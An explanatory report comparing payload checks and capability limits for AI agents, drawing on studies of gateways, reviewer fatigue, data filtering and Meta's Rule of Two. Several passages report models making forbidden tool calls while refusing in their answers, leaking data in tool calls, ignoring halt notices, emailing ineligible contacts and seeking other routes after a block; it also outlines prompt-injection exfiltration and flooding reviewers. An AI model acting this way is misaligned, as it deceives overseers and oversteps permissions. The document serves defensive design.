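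These are small or old models, and the versions with tools named them, so the wording changed along with the tools. The exact rates are weak evidence about current frontier models. But Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found a similar failure in six models at or near the frontier in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They used manipulative requests and counted runs in which a model made a forbidden call but refused in its final answer. Even with safety instructions, this happened 219 times, or in about 5% of runs.

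In some runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its answer but put the real social security number in the tool call. In another run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it, then tried to read four passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether it was allowed. The test's controls blocked the calls, but a deployer who relied on the model's judgement might not have had any.

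### A notice that asks agents to stop

A deployer or supplier could instead publish a notice stating what agents may not do. In June 2026, Munirathinam tested whether agents obey such a notice. The agent had to connect to a server and check its free disk space, but the server's greeting included a machine-readable notice prohibiting automated access. In a small first experiment, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code stopped in all 12 runs. When the prompt claimed that the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, while the other two agents still stopped.

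In a larger experiment, with 20 runs per model and no claim of authorisation, some models still didn't always obey. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in every run, GPT-4o in 75% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 55%. An open Llama model mostly failed to attempt the task.

Going ahead is right if the owner authorised the check, but the agent's only evidence of that was a sentence in its prompt, and an attacker can write the same sentence. A gateway could require a signed permission token instead.

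Notices were less effective once an agent had started work. Two OpenAI models finished their task in all 40 runs after a notice to halt, including 20 runs in which they acknowledged the notice. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 runs. Munirathinam then compared six models on a simpler task, with and without software that ended the run as soon as a halt notice appeared. The agents stopped by themselves in 28 of 120 runs (23%), and the software stopped all 120. The software was designed to end every such run, so its result shows only that it worked with six different models. All of the models have successors, which may behave better or worse.

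### A small firm's mailing list

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, September 2026) reported a test closer to ordinary office work. An agent running on a DeepSeek model had to email quarterly results to clients of a fictitious Hong Kong asset management firm. The database held 415 contacts, but the firm could lawfully email only 14 of them, because the others weren't clients, weren't professional investors or hadn't given valid consent. A simulated manager then complained six times that the number was too small, but never gave permission to contact anyone else.

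| Purpose in the agent's instructions | Enforced controls | Runs that emailed ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | None | 13 of 15 |
| Stated once | None | 4 of 15 |
| Not stated | A check before each email | 0 of 15 |
| Repeated at every step | The same check, and a contact search limited to eligible people | 0 of 15 |

In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people. Writing down who was eligible takes only a sentence, and it helped a great deal. But even with the purpose stated, the agent searched beyond the eligible group in all 15 runs, and in four of them it emailed people it shouldn't have.

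When the only control was the check before each email, the agent attempted two to twelve forbidden sends per run. It took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 under the full set of controls, and in two runs it reached nobody. The limited search worked better because the agent never saw the ineligible contacts. This suggests that the laboratory should check what the agent fetches as well as what it sends.

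The test also exposes a weakness in human review. Each email was well written and had correct figures, so a compliance officer reading them one by one would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the recipient list, and the officer could have found it only by comparing that list with the consent records.

The experiment used one fictitious firm and one task. Voroshilov scored the breaches alone and has a commercial interest in AI governance advice. Still, the difference between 13 runs and none is too large to be due to chance.

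Enforcement doesn't seem to discourage agents from attempting forbidden calls. In Cartagena and Teixeira's test, rules enforced outside the model reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. The test could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. Somebody will therefore have to keep dealing with what the gateway stops.

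### Nine restricted orders among 4,150 blocks

Suppose a chemical supplier checks 100,000 orders, ten of them for restricted compounds. The table applies the rates at which Shao and colleagues' ChemGuard-MS blocked, held and allowed requests to make or acquire compounds.

| Verdict | Restricted orders | Ordinary orders |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9.4 | 4,146 |
| Held for review | 0.6 | 20,974 |
| Allowed | 0 | 74,870 |

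About one block in 440 is correct, close to the one in 500 that payment companies reported for sanctions alerts. Restricted orders are much rarer among the held ones, where staff would review about 21,000 to find, on average, 0.6. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 1,750 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

These rates come from a benchmark, not real orders. Real customers buy some compounds far more often than others, so the real result could be better or worse. The figure of ten restricted orders is an assumption. If there were 100, about one block in 45 would be correct.

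The supplier could probably remove many of the holds by verifying each compound once, as the laboratory could. The false blocks are harder to remove because the software has identified those compounds and flagged them as suspicious.

Customer history can help with those. Suppose long-standing customers place 90% of the orders but only one of the ten restricted ones, and new customers place the rest. Among the new customers' orders, the check blocks 8.5 restricted ones and 414 ordinary ones, so one block in 50 is correct. Staff could investigate the new customers' blocked orders thoroughly and send long-standing customers whose orders are blocked a short query. A thief who takes over a long-standing customer's account would get only the short query, so the supplier should treat a new delivery address as it would a new customer.

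The supplier could also add a second check and block an order only if both checks flag it. Suppose the second check flags 90% of restricted orders and 5% of ordinary ones. If its errors are independent of the first check's, 8.5 correct blocks and 207 false ones remain, so one block in 26 is correct. But if the second check is another program that compares molecules with the same list, it will tend to flag the same harmless compounds. If it repeats 80% of the first program's false alarms, 3,317 of them remain and only one block in 390 is correct.

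| Change | Restricted orders blocked | Ordinary orders blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 4,146 | 1 in 440 |
| New customers' orders only | 8.5 | 414 | 1 in 50 |
| Second check, independent errors | 8.5 | 207 | 1 in 26 |
| Second check, mostly the same errors | 8.5 | 3,317 | 1 in 390 |

Blocking only exact matches with a control list would narrow the check further. A check that used only the federal registry would block about seven of the ten restricted orders and almost no ordinary ones, judging by how many compounds the registry helped flag in the benchmark. The supplier would avoid nearly all the work of handling false blocks but miss about two restricted orders that the broader check would have blocked. That may be acceptable for new recreational drugs but far too dangerous for nerve agents, so the supplier could keep the broader check for the most dangerous classes.

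### Two checks that miss the same cases

A second check can also reduce misses, if the supplier blocks an order when either check objects. Shao and colleagues point out a limit that holds whether or not the errors are independent:

chance that both miss ≤ the smaller of the two miss rates

Suppose one check misses 6% of restricted orders and another misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 0.6% of restricted orders get past both. If the second misses everything that the first misses, 6% get past both, and the supplier gains nothing from the second check.

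Anthropic published figures from a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier that checks Claude Code's actions blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If the two checks' errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of them. Using both checks would have stopped 89.6% of the commands.

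Anthropic published the results when it made the classifier the default, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code. But the comparison is still a reason not to assume that adding a human approval step makes a system much safer.

Two checks are more likely to fail on different cases if they use different facts. The laboratory's gateway can compare an order with the scientist's request, and the supplier can compare it with the customer's licence and delivery address. The supplier would add nothing by accepting the laboratory's verdict. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a version of separate checks in which each side's software reaches its own verdict, and any disagreement goes on the record of both responsible parties.

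### Who reviews a held order

The reviewer should understand the payload and should not be the person waiting for it. At the laboratory, the safety officer could review reagents and the finance manager could review payments to new accounts. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the system also records each approval under a named person, which makes careless approvals traceable.

Reviewers often get too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and links 105 to the user's review. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 the request for approval was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A reagent order that shows only a catalogue number has the same fault. The safety officer needs the identified compound, the amount, the running total, the recipient,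 the scientist's original request and the rule that stopped the order.

Even well-informed reviewers get used to approving requests. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

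*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a slower version of this in 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. Meanwhile, the wait for a review grew 3.5-fold. Approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. Some of the extra trust in agents may have been justified.

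If the supplier's reviewers were as careless as Anthropic's testers, they would uphold only 1.3 of the 9.4 correct blocks and release the rest. Chemists who know that software has already flagged an order should do much better. Still, the supplier could forbid reviewers to release anything that exactly matches the control list unless the customer produces a licence. Claude Code has a similar category of actions that its classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside destination.

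Sending more cases to reviewers can let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. Both figures are high because Turan chose difficult cases. The difference between them follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, which the simulation doesn't test.

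An attacker could exploit that tiredness. In the same simulation, a harmful request hidden among 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time if the system sent most routine actions for review. If it sent only about a quarter of them, the attack failed until the attacker added roughly twice as many harmless requests. Limiting how many held orders one agent can create would also help.

### Keeping the queue short

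If the supplier's 100,000 orders arrive over a year, about 84 are held each working day. A reviewer who clears 60 a day falls another 24 behind each day. After 20 working days, 480 orders are waiting, and a newly held order waits eight working days for review. The reviewer will then be under pressure to approve orders faster.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the deployer should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions. For example, a five-cent data purchase isn't worth a reviewer's time, so the gateway can refuse a doubtful one and let the agent look elsewhere.

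The deployer also needs to know whether the review works. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests inserting known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds measures such as how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a request. A low rejection rate may only mean that most requests are harmless, so the planted errors are better evidence. If reviewers approve the planted errors too, the agent is in practice unsupervised, even if the policy requires review.

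### What the agent does while it waits

An agent with a blocked or held task may look for another way to finish it. Anthropic describes a case where an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. A purchasing agent could similarly try another supplier, a smaller quantity or another name for the same compound.

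The gateway should therefore attach the hold to the substance and the purpose, so that a second attempt joins the first in the queue. It should also tell the agent that the order is waiting for a person and roughly how long that will take. An agent that gets only an error message has good reason to think the supplier's website is broken and to try elsewhere. While the order is on hold, the agent can do work that doesn't depend on the reagent, such as matching invoices.

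After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code instead goes back to asking the user to approve each action. That keeps programmers working, but the cases that triggered the most blocks then go to people who may be much worse than the classifier at judging them. After repeated blocks, a purchasing agent should stop the task and leave it for a member of staff.

An approval should cover only the order that the reviewer saw. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, the system carries out only the exact action approved, so the agent can't change two litres to 20 while the order is held. The price or the need may also change during that time, so the gateway can give each held order an expiry date. If nobody has reviewed the order by then, it should lapse, because otherwise anyone could get an order through without review by making the queue long enough.

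## Combining payload controls with capability controls

The laboratory could avoid most of this reviewing by removing the agent's ordering tool and having staff place every order from the agent's drafts. At three minutes per order, the 1,000 monthly orders in the invented reagent example would take staff 50 hours a month. The payload check in that example stopped about 22 orders a month, which would take five and a half hours to review at 15 minutes each, but it also missed one restricted order every five months.

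Removing the tool therefore adds about 44.5 hours of work a month. Even if staff spot every restricted substance in the drafts, that is about 220 hours for each restricted order prevented, or about €8,900 at €40 an hour. Spending that much would be well worth it to stop an order for a nerve agent precursor, but not to stop one for a mildly regulated solvent.

### Less to judge, or more to keep

The case for limiting what an agent can do is that it leaves less to judge and covers dangers nobody listed. In Silverlock's design, an agent might be allowed to read three named tables for ten minutes, and the software refuses everything else. Staff can test such a limit completely, whereas they can only estimate the error rate of a payload check.

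The opposing argument is that even a limited agent needs some access to do anything useful. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which specific actions the agent may take with it. An email tool that can send client A's results to client A can also send them to client B.

A payload check also records what the agent tried to send, to whom, and why the gateway stopped it. If the agent has no email tool, the laboratory cannot learn what it would have sent. These records can also show which abilities to remove. Silverlock proposes a regular review that suggests withdrawing a permission if many successful runs never used it. A person decides, because the permission may exist for a rare emergency. The review can also suggest wider permissions, but repeated refusals alone are poor evidence for widening them, since an attacker can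 repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can build a capability limit into a model by leaving out the training material that teaches a skill. The Chinese company Moonshot did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had learned to hack unintentionally, from security-related text in its general training data and security tasks among its practice exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

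It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

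The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still far better at hacking than K3. The higher failure rate matters even less to an attacker who can choose among targets. If the attacker has two flaws to try and the results are independent, the released model would exploit at least one 96% of the time, compared with 99% without the cuts.

Moonshot had a more modest aim than making the model harmless. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so the uncut version would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's model, but the released version was not. This is a reasonable standard if attackers simply use the best model they can download.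 It is less reassuring when Moonshot compares its model with closed ones, because their operators can refuse a request or close an account, while an open model may have few other barriers. The Decoder reports that when British and American government institutes tested K3, it helped with exploits and its safeguards didn't block the work.

The drawbacks of the cuts are harder to establish. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. It is clearly still good at programming, but a comparison with rivals can't show whether the uncut version was better. The cuts also affect defenders, who use the same skill to find flaws before attackers do. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect old software that gets little attention. Demand for the skill is strong enough that Alibaba's security laboratory trained a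 model specifically for such work, which it describes in *XekRung Technical Report* (2026).

### What filtering costs and how long it lasts

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the side effects more directly. They removed medical terms from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On medical text, their largest filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, but no worse in other subjects. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to a 30-fold reduction in computing power.

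A filtered model may also give wrong answers instead of declining to answer. One described bone cysts to a user as a type of bacteria. Further training helped, and models filtered word by word learned to refuse medical questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered model. A developer who filters out a subject should therefore train the model to decline questions about it.

Filtering is harder to undo than unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already learned it. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical ability took 13 times as much text after the best filtering as after a leading unlearning method. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained larger models without documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and caused no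 measurable loss on unrelated tests. The models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker with suitable text and the skill to use it could reverse the filter for less than $100. They found much the same in their own models, which predict how mutations affect proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made predictions worse for viruses and hardly affected the others, but restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 of computing time. Predictions also worsened much more for retroviruses than for the family that includes influenza, where they barely changed.

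Filtering mostly protects open-weight models against people who lack the data or expertise to retrain them. Its effect should last longer in a hosted model, because customers can't retrain the weights unless the company lets them.

There is also a political objection. *Position* (2026), a paper on how people could misuse alignment methods, warns that the technique lets a developer suppress any information it considers unwanted. When a gateway blocks an order, the customer knows that something happened and can complain, but someone who asks a filtered model a question may never learn that the answer was missing on purpose.

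Removing a tool is easier to reverse, but the effect can be hard to predict. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, describe a chemistry model that worked with separate optimisation software and found workable conditions for a new reaction within 15 experiments. They caution against crediting such a result to the model alone. To learn what an agent can do without a tool, a deployer has to test it with and without it. A restricted agent sometimes does better, as in the test with the Hong Kong mailing list, where the agent finished in about half as many steps once it could search only for eligible contacts.

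### Four cases

If the laboratory's agent tries to order a listed precursor of a chemical weapon, a payload rule works better than a capability control. The gateway can identify the compound and match it with the list, and the supplier also checks the order. Removing the ordering tool would stop the purchase too, but it would also block orders for harmless chemicals such as salt. Filtering chemistry out of the model wouldn't help, because an agent can copy a catalogue number without understanding it.

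A new and unlisted compound is harder to catch. Shao and colleagues' similarity screening missed about a third of newly controlled drugs whose core structure was new. Removing the agent's ordering tool would stop it from buying such a compound, but the laboratory can instead let it order only compounds that staff have already approved, and hold other orders for review. The gateway then only has to check whether a compound has been approved, which is much easier than detecting whether it is dangerous. If 30 of the 1,000 monthly orders are for compounds not yet approved, staff review those 30.

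An agent limited to a list of approved items can still buy ordinary ingredients for making something dangerous. Restricting its capabilities can help prevent this, for example by denying it software for planning chemical syntheses.

If someone asks the agent how to make a poison and it answers in plain text, no goods or money move, and a gateway that checks only tool calls won't check the answer. The laboratory could have a classifier read every reply, but it would have to distinguish instructions for making the poison from advice on cleaning up a spill, and the laboratory can't take back an answer once someone has read it. A model that never learned the method is safer, unless it can look the method up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the missing facts, the models used them well. Additional training called circuit breaking made it harder for the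 models to use the passages, but no defence they tested withstood retraining combined with a helpful passage. They add that when a search tool can find the information, a person could usually find it without the model.

A payment to a sanctioned company is the reverse case. Paying €400 to a front company takes the same ability as paying the solvent supplier, so there is no dangerous skill to remove. The only useful capability limit is to stop the agent from making payments at all. It is better for the laboratory to allow payments only to registered suppliers it has screened, and to cap the total in case the screening is wrong.

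### When an ability becomes a payload

The advice case is awkward because the answer is a payload but the knowledge behind it is a capability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could keep the dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let the model search it only for trusted users. A toxicologist would get a full answer and a stranger wouldn't, even though both used the same model. The agent's capabilities would then depend on what it may fetch, so the company could withdraw a user's access or check what someone looked up. This doesn't work for open-weight models, since anyone who has the text can give it to the model.

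Maiwald and colleagues mention a related technique that confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then produce one version with that part and one without, and offer the full version only to trusted users.

Code is also both a payload and a capability when the laboratory approves a program that adds to what the agent can do. The same is true of model weights. Publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro transferred files, but those files are a concern only because of what the model can do. China's draft export rules treat some AI technology this way. AsiaOne reports that they would ban exports of technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. An official applying such a rule has to test what the technology can do before classifying it.

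### The Rule of Two

Deployers can also let one kind of control decide where they need the other. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input from sources that the deployer can't trust.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with outsiders.

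Stealing data by prompt injection normally requires an agent that can read untrusted text, access sensitive data and send data out. An agent that needs all three abilities for a job should at least be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that reads the web and has access to the user's private details. The user confirms each booking, and the assistant may not visit web addresses it has composed, since these could carry private details to an attacker. A research assistant that reads the web and fills in forms gets a browser with no logged-in accounts. A coding agent with access to production systems may read only material from trusted authors.

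Only the research assistant loses an ability. The travel assistant can still make bookings and the coding agent can still read, but a person checks each booking and software checks who wrote the material the agent reads. Both checks are payload controls, and the deployer can use the Rule of Two to decide where to put them.

The laboratory's purchasing agent has all three properties, since it reads suppliers' quotations, can access client files and a bank account, and sends emails and payments. The laboratory could have a separate agent with no access to files or money read the quotations. Like the isolated model in FIDES, this agent should pass on only fixed fields, such as a catalogue number and a price, and the gateway should check them.

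Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two doesn't address agents' own mistakes. No attacker misled the agent in Hong Kong that emailed 220 people. An agent with access to private contacts, an email tool and only trusted input would satisfy the rule and could still make the same mistake.

### Removing tools after the agent reads something private

An agent may change its pair of properties during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with internet access and loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Silverlock's "Trust Ratchet" automates that change. When an agent requests protected data, the software removes the tools that could leak it. It releases the data only after every checkpoint has confirmed the new restrictions, so the agent doesn't get the data if one fails to respond. The tools stay unavailable until someone authorises a new task.

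Silverlock's finance agent collects a report from a payment company, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary. It can also open support cases with outside companies. The arrival of the report counts as a protected event, so the agent loses the support tool before it sees any of the figures. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow it, but the software blocks the attempt without anyone having to recognise the instruction as an attack or the history as confidential.

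At the laboratory, opening client A's file could remove the agent's web browser, ordering tool and all email except a tool that writes to client A's named contacts. That tool still needs a payload rule, and Silverlock agrees that restrictions on recipients and contents continue to matter. But the agent then can't order gloves in the same task. Broad restrictions will block a lot of harmless work like this, though the laboratory can use the refusals to divide later tasks more sensibly.

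The ratchet also assumes that each task runs under one fixed authority. If an agent serves a team and only Alice may see the revenue figures, the agent must not use them when answering Bob. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves this end to end.

### Choosing between them

The choice in the reagent example came down to a comparison that works for other tools too. Removing a tool is worthwhile if

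r × m × s × h > c

Here r is the number of restricted transfers the agent would attempt in a month, m is the share that the payload check misses, and s is the share of those missed transfers that later handlers also miss. h is the harm from each transfer that nobody can undo, and c is the extra monthly cost of doing the lawful work without the tool.

For the laboratory's orders, r is 2, m is 0.1 and c is about €1,780. If no later handler checks the orders, s is 1 and the laboratory should remove the tool when h exceeds €8,900. If the supplier catches 90% of the restricted orders that the laboratory's gateway missed, this threshold rises to €89,000. But if the supplier and the gateway use the same list, they will tend to miss the same orders, and s stays close to 1. If the laboratory placed only 50 orders a month, including the same two restricted ones, it would lose much less by removing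 the tool, and the threshold would fall to about €360.

For the worst harms, nobody can estimate r or h with any confidence. The laboratory can still ask the same questions without numbers:

1. How common is lawful use? If it is rare, remove the tool and let staff grant it for a single task.
2. Can a check recognise the restricted payload? If it usually can, keep the tool and block what matches. If not, allow only approved payloads and hold the others.
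3. Can anyone undo the harm? If so, the laboratory can accept more misses, keep good records and correct mistakes afterwards. If an approved list can't cover the work and the harm would be severe and permanent, remove the tool even though people use it often.
4. Does a later handler also check? This justifies a looser rule only if the handler has different information and can still stop the transfer.

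| Case | Recognisable? | Reversible? | Later check? | Lawful use | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed chemical | Usually | Until someone uses it | The supplier | Ordering is routine | Keep the tool and block listed compounds |
| Unlisted chemical | Often not | Until someone uses it | The supplier, perhaps with the same gaps | New compounds are a small share | Allow approved compounds and hold the rest |
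| Dangerous advice | Only by its meaning | No | Rarely | Common for safety, rare for production | Use a model without the knowledge and restrict what it can look up |
| Sanctioned payment | By name or account, unless the owner is hidden | Seldom | Banks, but perhaps nobody for stablecoins | Paying is routine | Keep the tool, pay only screened suppliers and cap the total |

The answers can change while the task stays the same. If the solvent supplier asks for stablecoins instead of a bank transfer, the payee and amount may be identical, but the laboratory can lose the bank's check and much of its chance of recovering the money. If only one supplier asks for this, and only a few times a year, the agent shouldn't have a permanent stablecoin wallet. A member of staff can fund one for each invoice.
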